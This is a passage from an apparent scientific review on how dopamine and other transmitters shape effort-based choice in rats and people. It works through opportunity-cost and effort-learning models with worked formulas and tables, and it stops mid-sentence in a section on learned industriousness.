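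Drugs that block the dopamine transporter can also make otherwise untreated rats work more. Salamone and colleagues describe several that increased lever pressing on a progressive ratio schedule when chow was freely available. Genetic changes can have similar effects. Mice with fewer dopamine transporters chose high-effort options more often. So did mice given extra D2 receptors in the accumbens in adulthood, although they didn't eat more or value the food differently.

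Mice with extra D2 receptors in the striatum throughout life, by contrast, choose less work. The effect of a change in dopamine signaling therefore depends on when it happens, perhaps because a developing brain adjusts to it. The effect may also depend on whether the change alters dopamine's brief bursts or its background level. In another experiment that Salamone and Correa describe, a genetic change greatly reduced the bursts in mice without reducing how hard they worked on a progressive ratio schedule. Those mice may have relied on the background level.

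A drug could increase lever pressing without increasing useful work. It could make a rat restless, or so inflexible that it keeps pressing a lever that has become a poor source of food. The best evidence of useful work comes from the barrier maze, where bupropion restored climbing in rats given tetrabenazine. Those rats earned more food per trial, which extra running around alone would not have achieved.

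The effects of amphetamine, which makes neurons release more dopamine, are less clear. Bardgett and colleagues gave it to rats at a dose that roughly doubles how much they move about. In one of two comparisons, the rats kept choosing the barrier arm for significantly longer as its reward shrank, but in the other the difference was not statistically significant. Amphetamine also partly counteracted the D1 and D2 blockers. It did not change how long rats given no other drug took to finish a trial, so greater speed probably doesn't fully explain its effect on choice.

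Perseveration is harder to rule out. After six climbs, only two pellets remained behind the barrier, the same as in the open arm, so a seventh climb would have been wasted effort. A higher average number of trials before giving up could therefore reflect either a greater willingness to work or a failure to adjust. Chen and Johnston faced the same problem with rats given chemotherapy, and they suspected inflexibility.

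In other tasks, amphetamine can reduce effort. Some doses suppress lever pressing without increasing chow intake, which is also what an appetite suppressant would do. In a task where rats could earn more by choosing a harder visual discrimination, the same dose of amphetamine made rats that had usually avoided the hard version choose it more often and rats that had usually preferred it choose it less often.

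### The accumbens and the ACC

The evidence that dopamine affects physical effort is strongest for the accumbens. Depleting or blocking dopamine there makes rats switch from pressing the lever to eating the chow, but doing so in the upper striatum does not. The core, the central part of the accumbens, seems especially important. Injecting tetrabenazine into the core produced the switch, but injecting it just above the core did not. In another experiment, activating the dopamine neurons that supply the accumbens and nearby areas made rats start more bouts of work for sucrose, while activating those that supply the upper striatum did not.

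When experimenters shut down the dopamine pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the accumbens in monkeys, the animals chose high-effort options less often but still learned normally from rewards. Willingness to work can therefore be reduced without disrupting all of dopamine's functions.

The evidence on dopamine in the ACC conflicts. Walton and colleagues depleted it without changing rats' choices in the barrier maze, and the depleted rats responded as much as control rats to changes in barrier height and reward size. Schweimer, Saft and Hauber (2005) used the same toxin and a similar maze in *Involvement of catecholamine neurotransmission in the rat anterior cingulate*, but their depleted rats chose the barrier arm less often than sham-operated rats.

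The two lesions may have destroyed different fibers. Schweimer and colleagues measured theirs by the loss of fibers containing tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make both dopamine and norepinephrine, and found that nearly all such fibers in the ACC were gone. The toxin can kill both kinds of fiber, so they attribute their result to catecholamines, the chemical family that includes both transmitters, rather than to dopamine alone. Norepinephrine fibers also release much of the dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so a lesion that spared them could leave a good deal of dopamine in place, while one that destroyed them would remove more dopamine as well as norepinephrine. It is uncertain whether this explains the disagreement. Bardgett and colleagues attribute it to differences in method without saying which, and *Amphetamine reduces reward encoding and stabilizes neural dynamics*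 (2020) still treats it as unsettled.

Blocking receptors avoids part of this problem, because it stops dopamine from acting no matter which fibers released it. Schweimer and Hauber, in *Dopamine D1 receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex regulate effort-based decision making*, injected blockers into the ACC. The D1 blocker made rats choose the barrier less often, but the D2 blocker did not. *Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Instrumental Learning* found that rats with D1 receptors blocked in the ACC failed to learn to work for a reward, and attributed this to an intolerance of effort. These injections act within minutes, whereas rats with lesions have days or weeks to adapt. That could explain why Walton's rats behaved normally. If so, the ACC normally uses dopamine in these choices but can function without much of it.

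*Inhibition of Catechol-O-methyltransferase Does Not Alter Effort-Related Choice Behavior* tested another way to raise dopamine in the cortex, a drug that blocks the enzyme catechol-O-methyltransferase. This enzyme breaks down dopamine and matters most in the prefrontal cortex, which has few transporters to remove dopamine. The drug did not change how male mice chose between lever pressing and free chow. Extra dopamine in the cortex may not increase effort, even if some dopamine is necessary there.

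### Dopamine and effort in people

Amphetamine has a similar effect in healthy people. Wardle and colleagues reported in 2011 that volunteers chose high-effort options more often after taking it (cited by Salamone and colleagues). Amphetamine also raises norepinephrine, so the effect may not be due to dopamine alone. A brain-imaging experiment found that people whose striatum released more dopamine also tended to choose more effort, but this correlation does not show which caused the other.

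Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that patients who are off their medication choose easier options and squeeze less hard for rewards. In 2015, Chong and colleagues tested patients on and off dopamine medication and found that they would exert more effort for reward when on it. Testing the same patients in both states removes many differences between people, but the medication also makes movement easier, so patients may accept a harder squeeze without caring any more about the reward.

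In another experiment, early-stage patients who were untreated or off medication squeezed a grip less forcefully than healthy people did, particularly when the reward was small. The reduction in force was greater in patients who had lost more dopamine terminals in the putamen, part of the upper striatum. This seems at odds with the rat experiments, in which depleting dopamine in the upper striatum did not shift animals to chow. But the two results may concern different aspects of motivation, since the grip task measured vigor and the rat experiments measured choice of food.

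*What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study of vigor by Beierholm and colleagues, who gave people a placebo or L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, during a task that rewarded quick responses. People responded faster when the average reward rate was higher, and L-DOPA strengthened that relationship.

Findings on mental effort differ between rats and people. D1 and D2 blockers made rats less willing to press a lever many times but did not change their choices between easy and hard attention tasks. Healthy people took on more demanding mental work after methylphenidate, and modeling suggested that they gave more weight to the work's benefits relative to its costs. Parkinson's patients avoided demanding mental tasks less when on dopamine medication, even when no reward was offered. Periche-Tomas and colleagues suspect that the rat experiments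 missed an effect because they did not target the prefrontal and cingulate circuits that mental effort may depend on.

Sulpiride blocks D2 dopamine receptors, yet it too made healthy people more willing to do mental work, especially those whose striatum made little dopamine. This is probably because some D2 receptors sit on dopamine neurons and limit how much dopamine they release, so blocking them can raise dopamine. Knowing that a drug blocks dopamine receptors is therefore not enough to predict whether it will make someone work more or less.

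### Side effects

Most ways of changing dopamine affect more than effort. Tetrabenazine, which doctors prescribe for the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease, can cause depression, fatigue and apathy. Many antipsychotic drugs block D2 receptors, and Bardgett and colleagues suggest that these drugs could worsen some of the decision-making problems in schizophrenia. One of them, haloperidol, slowed the rats' movements in the maze as well as changing their choices.

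Drugs that raise dopamine carry risks including psychotic reactions and abuse. Cocaine, for example, blocks the dopamine transporter. Salamone and Correa describe newer transporter blockers that bind differently and may therefore be less likely to be abused. Several reverse the effects of tetrabenazine in rats, but that does not show that people could take them safely for long periods.

Dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, can also cause impulse-control disorders. Some people who take them for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. They may work very hard for the wrong thing, but not necessarily because their effort cost is lower. Healthy people who took the agonist pramipexole for two weeks became better at choosing options that brought rewards but no better at avoiding losses. Modeling suggested that the drug made learned values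 fade more slowly. If it preserves what people have learned about wins more than what they have learned about losses, it could encourage gambling without lowering the effort cost.

### Other transmitters

Adenosine works against dopamine in the accumbens, where its A2A receptors sit on many of the same neurons as D2 receptors. In the experiments that Periche-Tomas and colleagues review, stimulating A2A receptors in the accumbens shifted rats from pressing the lever to eating the chow, much as dopamine loss does. Blocking these receptors restored pressing in rats on haloperidol or tetrabenazine. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors less selectively, also counteracted haloperidol. A change in adenosine can therefore make an animal work more without the need for a dopamine drug.

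These accumbens neurons inhibit the ventral pallidum, a region below the striatum, by releasing GABA. Stimulating GABA receptors there also made rats press the lever less and eat more chow, without changing which food they preferred when both were free. Acetylcholine also seems to discourage effort. A drug that stimulates one class of acetylcholine receptors in the accumbens had the same effect on rats. Healthy people who took biperiden, which blocks some receptors of that class, became more willing to exert physical effort.

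Norepinephrine may help an animal exert effort once it has taken on a task. In monkeys, norepinephrine neurons became more active as the animals exerted more force, while dopamine neurons responded more to the expected reward. Clonidine, which reduces norepinephrine, made monkeys squeeze with less force without making them less sensitive to reward. But clonidine also lowers dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and raising norepinephrine with atomoxetine did not make rats press a lever more.

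The results for serotonin differ between species. Fluoxetine, which raises serotonin, reduced both lever pressing and chow intake in rats. But in a study of 58 healthy people, those who took a similar drug, escitalopram, for eight weeks became more willing to squeeze a handgrip for money, and earned more, than those who took a placebo. In a model of their choices, this was explained by a lower effort cost, with no change in how much they valued the money. In Parkinson's patients, a week of the related drug citalopram increased effort in those who were already motivated and reduced it in those who were more apathetic.

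## Does dopamine signal the cost of time or the worth of effort?

Rats with extra dopamine often work harder, and there are at least two possible explanations. Dopamine may track the opportunity cost of time, which is the reward an animal forgoes while idle. More dopamine should then make the animal hurry. Niv and colleagues developed this idea mathematically and proposed that tonic dopamine signals the average reward rate. Alternatively, dopamine may set how much effort a reward is worth. More of it should then make the animal work harder wherever harder work earns more, even if it saves no time.

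### How fast to act

In their model, a simulated rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever or grooming, and also a latency, which is the time it takes to complete the action. Hurrying has a cost, since three presses in one second are harder work than three presses in three seconds. The model represents this cost as C/τ, where τ is the latency and C is a constant. Taking longer has an opportunity cost, because the rat can do nothing else in the meantime. If it earns R̄ per second on average, an action that lasts τ seconds forgoes R̄τ. The two costs add up to

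C/τ + R̄τ

This total is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

−C/τ² + R̄ = 0, which gives τ = √(C/R̄)

The table shows the total cost for several latencies when C is 4.

| Latency in seconds | Cost when R̄ = 1 | Cost when R̄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 |

The best latency is inversely proportional to the square root of the average reward rate. Raising the rate from 1 to 4 cuts the best latency from 2 seconds to 1, and doubling the rate shortens it by only about 29 percent. This is a weaker relationship than the inverse proportionality that Niv and colleagues loosely describe.

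The formula holds for ratio schedules, where a press is equally likely to be rewarded however long the rat takes to make it. On interval schedules, a longer wait makes the next press more likely to be rewarded, so the rat does better by pressing more slowly. In *How fast to work*, Niv, Daw and Dayan use this to explain why animals respond faster on ratio schedules even when rewards arrive equally often on both.

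The average reward rate also depends on what the rat does, because it is rewards minus costs, averaged over time. Suppose each press earns a reward worth 4, and ignore eating time and any fixed cost of pressing. At a latency of 2 seconds, hurrying costs 2 per press, so the rat gains 2 per press, or 1 per second. If the reward doubles to 8, the rat would gain 3 per second at its old pace, and at that rate the best latency is about 1.15 seconds. Speeding up to that latency raises the gain to about 3.9 per second, which justifies a little more speed, until the rat settles at a latency of 1 second and a gain of 4 per second. It stops there because the cost of hurrying eventually rises faster than the reward per second.

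Because the average reward rate, R̄, is the same whatever the rat is doing, a higher R̄ should speed up all its actions. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so its R̄ is higher, and it should groom quickly to get back to the lever. The model can also explain why hungry animals sometimes work harder for water, even though water doesn't relieve their hunger.

To simulate dopamine depletion, Niv and colleagues cut R̄ to 40 percent of its normal value, which makes the best latency about 1.6 times as long. The simulated rats made fewer presses, and the drop was larger when each pellet required more presses, as in Salamone's experiments. They slowed down on every schedule, but when one press earned a pellet they spent most of the session eating, so slower pressing barely changed the total. The larger drop therefore did not come from a special aversion to long runs of presses. The rats on tetrabenazine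 in the previous section fit this explanation less well, because they mainly took longer breaks to eat chow.

The model also doesn't easily explain why dopamine depletion changes which arm rats choose in the barrier maze. Lower tonic dopamine should make a rat slower without immediately changing its preference. Niv and colleagues therefore attribute the change to phasic dopamine, which they think rats use to learn what each arm is worth. If depletion halves this learning signal, four pellets count as two and one pellet counts as half. The advantage of climbing then shrinks from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may not be enough to justify the climb.

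Since this takes learning, a dopamine-depleted rat should still climb on its first trial, but more slowly. After the D1 blocker, Bardgett's rats switched sooner than that would suggest, although blocking a receptor is not the same as depleting dopamine.

### When to leave

The average reward rate matters for persistence as well as speed. A bird picking berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties. According to the marginal value theorem, a result in foraging theory, the bird should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, including travel time between bushes. *When is it Worth Working?* describes a less exact version, in which animals leave when the yield is sufficiently below average, given how far away other patches are and whether they may have changed.

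Suppose that after t minutes the bird has gathered

10(1 − e^(−t/5)) berries

Its rate of gain is the derivative, 2e^(−t/5), which starts at 2 berries a minute and falls steadily. Setting this equal to the average rate R̄ gives the time to leave:

t = 5 ln(2/R̄)

If the bird averages 0.5 berries a minute, it should leave a bush after about 6.9 minutes, with 7.5 berries. If it averages 1 berry a minute, it should leave after about 3.5 minutes, with 5 berries. The bird would achieve the first average by following the rule if the bushes were about 8 minutes apart, and the second if they were about a minute and a half apart.

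A higher opportunity cost shortens a pursuit but speeds up the work within it. In this example, doubling the average rate halves the time at each bush, while each action takes about 29 percent less time under the formula from Niv and colleagues. The bird therefore makes about 29 percent fewer pecks per bush, if we ignore that faster picking empties a bush sooner. An observer who measured only the bird's speed might wrongly conclude that it had become more persistent.

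In Salamone's experiments, drugs that raise dopamine made rats press a lever more on progressive ratio schedules. If dopamine signaled the cost of time, these drugs should have made the rats give up sooner, because a long run of presses takes a lot of time. The increase in pressing makes sense if dopamine raises the amount of effort a pellet is worth. The cost-of-time theory could explain this result only if the drugs also acted in some other way, perhaps by strengthening phasic dopamine.

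### Does dopamine follow the reward rate?

Experimenters at the University of Michigan measured dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens while they varied how often the rats earned sugar pellets. A rat began each trial by poking its nose into a lit hole, waited about a second for a burst of noise, and then chose the hole to the left or right. Each side delivered a pellet with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, and the probabilities changed every 40 to 60 trials without warning. The rats started trials sooner when they had recently earned more, as the model predicts.

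The experimenters sampled fluid from the accumbens of six rats once a minute and measured 19 substances. Dopamine was by far the most strongly related to the reward rate, although the reward rate explained only about 15 percent of its variation. The number of trials a rat attempted explained none of the remaining variation, so dopamine was not simply rising with activity. This supports the proposal by Niv and colleagues, except that dopamine followed the reward rate from minute to minute rather than over the long run.

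The experimenters then used electrodes that detect changes in dopamine within a fraction of a second. Dopamine rose in steps during each trial, when the rat poked the first hole, when it heard the noise, and when a click signaled that a pellet was coming. It fell once the rat had the pellet. In all six rats, these changes matched the value of the expected reward, discounted for delay, better than errors in predicting it. These fast changes may therefore explain the minute-by-minute result without a separate slow signal. When rewards are frequent, a rat expects more and spends more of each minute close to its next pellet, and both would raise its average dopamine level.

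To test whether dopamine caused the rats to act, the experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons for half a second. When they did this at the start of a trial, rats that were not already waiting at the holes started sooner, with a median latency of 2.16 seconds instead of 2.64. The rats were more likely to set off, but they did not run faster. When the light came on as a rat entered the left or right hole, it became more likely to choose the same side next time.

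Brief dopamine signals can therefore affect both learning and willingness to work, which does not fit a strict division between tonic dopamine for vigor and phasic dopamine for learning. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* describes a possible explanation from rat experiments at New York University, in which dopamine's effect depended on its timing relative to acetylcholine.

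The Michigan experiment cannot separate the cost of time from the worth of effort, because making pellets more likely makes each trial worth more and also increases the reward lost with each idle second. The experimenters did not vary how much effort a trial required.

Later work provides some evidence for a slower signal. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, a 2024 experiment in mice, found that when the recent reward rate was higher, dopamine activity was higher from before a trial began until after its outcome. The values of particular actions and outcomes affected dopamine only around the corresponding events. The study also separated the effect of reward rate from that of movement. Its results are stronger evidence that dopamine carries information about reward rate than the minute-long samples were, but they do not show what the animal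 uses that information for.

Experiments on movement have given conflicting results about how much fast dopamine signals matter. In a 2025 experiment described by McGill University, Haixin Liu, Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues altered these signals during movement and found no effect on vigor. The Parkinson's drug levodopa (L-DOPA) instead worked by raising the background level of dopamine. The lack of effect on vigor fits the results from the Michigan rats, which set off sooner after a pulse of dopamine but ran no faster.

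*Dopamine dynamics are dispensable for movement but promote reward responses* found that mice worked less vigorously for rewards when their dopamine neurons could no longer release dopamine in response to electrical impulses. The mice could still move normally and learn which cues predicted reward. Fast dopamine signals may therefore help an animal engage with a rewarding task even if they do not control the speed of each movement.

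In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) found that how vigorously people reached depended on how much reward they expected and on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. These effects appeared even during the reach. Dopamine neurons respond to the same quantities, but Korbisch and Ahmed inferred dopamine's involvement from how people moved, so their result does not contradict Liu's more direct test.

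### Separating time from effort

People act faster when their time is worth more. Nair, Niyogi and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, had people tap a key to catch fish in a computer game. The price of a fish changed every 12 or 13 seconds, and the same game earnings were worth £4 in one environment and 50 pence in the other. In a laboratory group of 21 and an online group of 90, people tapped faster when fish were worth more.

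Sometimes the fishing rod broke, and the player had to tap another key five times to fix it. These taps earned nothing, but people made them faster in the environment that paid more. The only benefit of tapping faster was getting back to fishing sooner, so this is good evidence that opportunity cost affects vigor. It does not show that dopamine is responsible, because Nair and colleagues did not measure or alter dopamine.

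In *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), healthy people took levodopa on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In one task, squeezing harder finished the work sooner. In the other, every squeeze lasted the same time, but squeezing harder earned more reward. Levodopa increased force only in the second task. If dopamine signaled the cost of time, it should have increased force in the first.

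In a model of the participants' behavior, levodopa likewise left the opportunity cost of time unchanged but altered the ratio of effort cost to reward value. That ratio can fall because the effort cost falls or because the reward value rises. If the drug had only lowered the effort cost, people might also have squeezed harder to save time, since that took effort too. The results may therefore fit better with the reward becoming more valuable to them, although it is puzzling that their time did not become more valuable too.

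An experiment with Parkinson's patients suggests a similar conclusion. Patients moved their eyes toward a target for a reward that either depended on their performance or was guaranteed. A guaranteed reward gives patients no reason to try harder to get it, but it makes the situation richer and could raise the cost of time. If dopamine signaled that cost, patients on medication should have responded more to guaranteed rewards. Instead, medication made them move more vigorously for rewards that depended on performance, while patients off medication moved more vigorously for guaranteed ones.

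The best human evidence that dopamine signals the cost of time is Beierholm's study, described in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, in which L-DOPA strengthened the relationship between average reward rate and speed. But the task rewarded quick responses, so responding faster could earn more as well as save time. The results in *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making* are similarly ambiguous. People decided faster when larger rewards were available, and haloperidol weakened this effect whether the cost was effort or delay. Dopamine evidently helps link reward to speed, but it could do so by making either the reward or the time seem more valuable.

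In *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure depending on striatal dopamine*, Hofmans, Papadopetraki and colleagues gave healthy people methylphenidate to test whether it changes how they weigh the opportunity cost of mental work. The drug made them choose work over leisure more often, and the size of this effect depended on how much dopamine their striatum could make. If the drug had only made the leisure they were giving up seem more valuable, they should have chosen work less often.

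Even if dopamine affects how much effort a reward is worth, it may not carry information about effort itself. *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* describes an experiment by Gan and colleagues that varied effort and reward separately. Rats had a standard option, 16 lever presses for one pellet, and an alternative that changed either the number of presses, to 2 or 32, or the reward, to four pellets or none. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens mainly followed the size of the reward, not the number of presses.

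The animal could then compare this reward signal with an effort cost computed elsewhere. More dopamine would make it work harder by raising the benefit without changing the effort cost. This account fits the levodopa experiment better than a signal for the cost of time does, and it still allows reward rate to influence dopamine. It is harder to reconcile with Aberman and Salamone's finding that dopamine depletion acted like an increase in the effort of each press rather than a fall in the value of food.

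### Working for a whole day's water

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, and the animal gets food or water afterwards whatever it does. In *Rational regulation of water-seeking effort in rodents*, Reinagel (2021) studied rats that had to earn all their water. A rat could start a trial at any time of day by licking a sensor. It then judged which way a noisy pattern of dots was moving, and earned a drop of water if it was right. The rats were right about three-quarters of the time. Reinagel kept the drop size constant for one or two weeks before changing it.

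Four rats with round-the-clock access to the task did more trials per day when each trial gave less water. They also drank more when water was easier to earn, which a rat that simply needed a fixed amount would not do. They stayed healthy on 8 to 10 milliliters a day when drops were small, but earned up to three times as much when drops were large.

Reinagel describes this with a formula for the net value of a day's work:

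(α + 1) ln(wL + 1) − wL − βL

L is the number of trials and w is the average amount of water earned per trial, so wL is the day's water. α is the amount the rat would drink if getting water took no effort, and β is the effort cost of one trial. Each additional milliliter is worth less than the one before, and drinking more than α makes the rat worse off. With Reinagel's illustrative values of 25 for α and 0.01 for β, the best amounts of work are as follows.

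| Water per trial (ml) | Trials per day | Water per day (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,364 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 1,533 | 7.7 |
| 0.02 | 817 | 16.3 |
| 0.1 | 226 | 22.6 |

The model predicts that rats will work less again at very low wages, because the water is no longer worth the effort. Reinagel did not test this, since the rats would have had too little to drink. The model also needs a better test because Reinagel designed its equations around these data. For two of the four rats that worked under both two-hour and round-the-clock access, a fixed daily intake for each schedule explained the results about as well as the model did.

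These results are consistent with the link between reward rate and vigor, because a rat can work quickly and still stop early. Niv and colleagues ignored that a reward loses value as an animal becomes satiated during a session. That is reasonable over half an hour but not over a day in which the animal can earn everything it needs. Small drops also keep a rat thirsty, which makes each milliliter more valuable and partly offsets the smaller reward.

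The effect of reward size on effort also depends on how quickly rewards change. In an experiment that changed the reward many times within two hours, rodents worked more vigorously for larger rewards. Reinagel points out that an animal can safely save its effort for a few minutes until rewards improve, but cannot wait weeks for water.

The value of another trial can fall well before a rat has replaced the water it lacks. When Reinagel limited access to two hours a day, the model's estimate of this value had halved by trial 39 for one rat and trial 22 for another. By then, each rat had drunk only about 0.9 milliliters after 22 hours without water. Their actual rate of work also dropped steeply. Reinagel suggests that thirst-sensitive neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain, compute this value and influence dopamine.

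Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, found that after rats had eaten their fill of food, dopamine release in the accumbens fell for food but rose for sugar solution. The earlier pattern returned once the rats were hungry again. A signal for one overall reward rate would not move in opposite directions for two rewards, so at least this part of the dopamine response seems to reflect what a particular reward is currently worth to the animal.

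## How are effort costs learned, and can experience change them?

People and animals learn from experience how much effort a task requires, and experience can probably also change how much they mind that effort. Someone who starts cycling to work over a hill uses a certain amount of energy on each ride, and uses less as they get fitter. They also have an expectation of how hard the ride will be, which may be badly wrong in the first week. They also mind hard work to some degree, which researchers try to measure with the steepness k in the discounting formula. If they go back to taking the bus, they may have learned that the hill is harder than it looked, or they may have come to dislike the same amount of work more.

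Expectations of effort can also be biased. Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione (*A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*) offered 46 people treadmill routes for different sums of money. People estimated that a route would take more energy when it paid more, even though the sums were assigned at random.

How much someone minds effort is harder to measure. In *Make it worth it*, Kramer, Krabbendam and colleagues (2025) showed 146 people aged 13 to 25 either two or four pairs of made-up spellings and had them learn which spelling in each pair usually earned points. Participants then chose between repeating the four-pair version for €2 and the two-pair version for a smaller sum, which the experimenters adjusted until the participant had no clear preference. Someone who reaches that point when the easier version pays €1.50 is giving up 50 cents to avoid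 the harder one. But a person who found four pairs unusually difficult might give up the same amount without disliking effort more than others do.

### Learning how hard a task will be

An effort prediction error is the difference between the effort a task required and the effort the agent expected. An agent can use it to correct its next prediction:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (required effort − old expectation)

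The learning rate, α, is usually between 0 and 1. If someone expects a squeeze to take 30 percent of their maximum force and it takes 50 percent, a learning rate of 0.6 raises the expectation to 42 percent. If the next squeeze also takes 50 percent, the expectation rises to about 47 percent. A positive error means the work was harder than expected, so it is bad news, unlike a positive reward prediction error.

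Bi, Grohn and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning*, measured people's expectations of effort directly. Participants squeezed a handgrip to raise the fluid in an on-screen thermometer to a target and hold it there. The target was always at the same height, but the force needed to reach it changed, so people could learn the requirement only by squeezing. Their force rose to a first plateau within about a quarter of a second, before they could make much use of what they saw. In the 28 participants analyzed, this plateau closely matched the force required on the previous trial. People squeezed too weakly at first when the requirement suddenly rose and too hard when it fell.

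People adjusted their expectations less after each error when the required force varied more at random, which makes sense because a single trial is then less useful for predicting the next. Surprisingly, they also adjusted less in blocks where the average requirement changed more often, even though old information goes out of date faster in such blocks. However, this analysis excluded the sudden changes and the trials just after them, when fast learning would have helped most.

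This experiment shows that people learn to predict how much force a task needs, but not that they learn how unpleasant the force is, because they could not choose an easier option. In 2014, Skvortsova and colleagues gave people that choice. Participants chose between two symbols, which determined the odds of a larger or smaller sum of money and of a harder or easier squeeze. In some pairs, the symbols differed in how much money they tended to bring, and in others, in how much effort they tended to require. People learned to choose the symbols that brought more money and the ones that required less force, and the same prediction-error rule accounted for both kinds of learning. In brain scans, expected reward correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, while expected effort correlated with activity in other regions, including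 the dorsal ACC.

*Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* (2025) used a version of Skvortsova's task in which the rewards were pictures of puppies. It taught reward and effort in separate blocks because earlier participants had struggled when the two were mixed. In young people with symptoms of depression, the study linked anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure or interest, to problems with both kinds of learning. Someone who is slow to learn that a task is easy may avoid it and appear unmotivated, even if they mind effort no more than anyone else.

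Drugs can also affect this learning. In *Beyond negative valence* (2017), two weeks on an antidepressant that acts on serotonin strengthened people's learning signals for both reward and effort. When such a drug changes how hard people work, it may have changed how much reward and effort they expect, as well as how much they mind the effort.

### Learning when effort pays

An agent that knows how hard a task is must still decide how hard to try. Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, start with a formula for the value of trying:

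value = r × effort / (difficulty + effort) − c × effort

Here r is the reward for success and c is the cost of each unit of effort. The fraction effort / (difficulty + effort) is the chance of success, which rises with effort but never reaches 1. Each unit of effort costs the same, unlike in the squared formula from the first section, but each adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The value is highest when

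effort = √(difficulty × r / c) − difficulty

If this comes out negative, the best effort is zero. The table shows the best effort when c is 0.2.

| Difficulty | Best effort for a reward of 1 | Best effort for a reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 2.5 | 1.04 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An easy task needs little effort, and a very hard one is not worth the effort. The agent should stop trying once the difficulty reaches r/c, so doubling the effort cost, c, halves the difficulty at which it gives up.

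Animals do not solve this equation, so Verguts and colleagues also built a model that learns by trial and error. A loop between the ACC and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, chooses between two options, Boost and No Boost. Boosting strengthens the signals in the parts of the cortex that carry out the task, so that the correct action wins out over its competitors more reliably. After each trial, the model updates the value of the option it used:

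new value = old value + α × (R − c × x − old value)

R is the reward the model received, and x is 1 if it boosted and 0 if it did not. Suppose that boosting has a value of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and c is 0.2. If the model boosts, the value of boosting rises to 1.4 after a reward of 2 and falls to 0.4 after no reward.

In this model, dopamine carries the feedback about reward and cost. The model learns whether boosting is worthwhile in a given situation, but the effort cost, c, stays fixed. Experience can therefore make it exert effort more or less readily without changing c. The same could be true of an AI whose designers fixed the cost.

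The model also applies to mental effort. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word, which is harder when the word names a different color, such as "red" in blue ink. These mismatches cause people less trouble when most trials contain them. The model reproduces this result because it learns that boosting is worthwhile when most trials are hard.

Verguts and colleagues trained the model normally on a maze with a barrier in the arm that held more food. They then simulated the loss of dopamine by making boosting unavailable and had the model choose an arm. The intact model preferred the barrier arm, while the impaired one preferred the easy arm. Without a barrier, both preferred the larger reward, as Salamone's rats did.

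Verguts and colleagues explain the reversal with an easier task that pays 1 and a harder task that pays 1.5. Without boosting, an agent might succeed at the easier task 90 percent of the time and the harder one 50 percent of the time, for expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.75. If boosting raises its chances to 99 and 90 percent, the expected rewards become 0.99 and 1.35, and the harder task becomes the better choice as long as the effort cost of boosting is not too high.

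The impaired model can no longer exert extra effort, and its choices change at once, even though it retains what it learned about where the food is and its effort cost has not risen. This fits the quick effect of the D1 blocker on Bardgett's rats better than Niv's explanation does, because Niv's relies on gradual learning. But an animal that could not exert extra effort should often fail the test with two barriers, which rats on haloperidol usually passed. The simulation also leaves out any effect of dopamine loss on learning, because the model was trained before it was impaired.

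### Learning to value effort

Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, point out that people and other animals usually avoid effort but sometimes seek it out. Some people climb mountains or run ultramarathons because these are hard. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that effort can make its results more valuable and can also be valuable in itself.

Psychologists call the first of these effects effort justification. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* (2020) describes an experiment by Aronson and Mills in which women had to read sexual material aloud before they could join a discussion group. Those who read more embarrassing material gave higher ratings to a dull-sounding discussion of animal sexual behavior. However, embarrassment is not quite the same as effort, and someone who values a group more after a hard initiation would not necessarily choose to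 go through another hard initiation.

Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness explains how effort itself might become valuable. If reward repeatedly follows hard work, the feeling of working hard becomes a secondary reinforcer, something an animal values because it has come with reward, as people value money. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the early evidence, which came from rats and children. They worked harder and persisted longer at a task if they had previously earned rewards for a hard task rather than an easy one.

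This result could occur even if the animals minded effort as much as before. A rat that has earned food through hard work may expect hard work to bring food again. Similarly, in the model by Verguts and colleagues, success after boosting raises the value of boosting while its cost, c, stays the same.

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tried to rule out this explanation by removing the reward from the final task. First, 121 people saw a series of letters and had to spot any letter that matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. One group was paid according to the difficulty of the block and how strongly their hearts responded, a sign of mental effort. The other group received random payments from the same range. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of addition problems, from 1 to 5, knowing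 that they would earn nothing for solving them.

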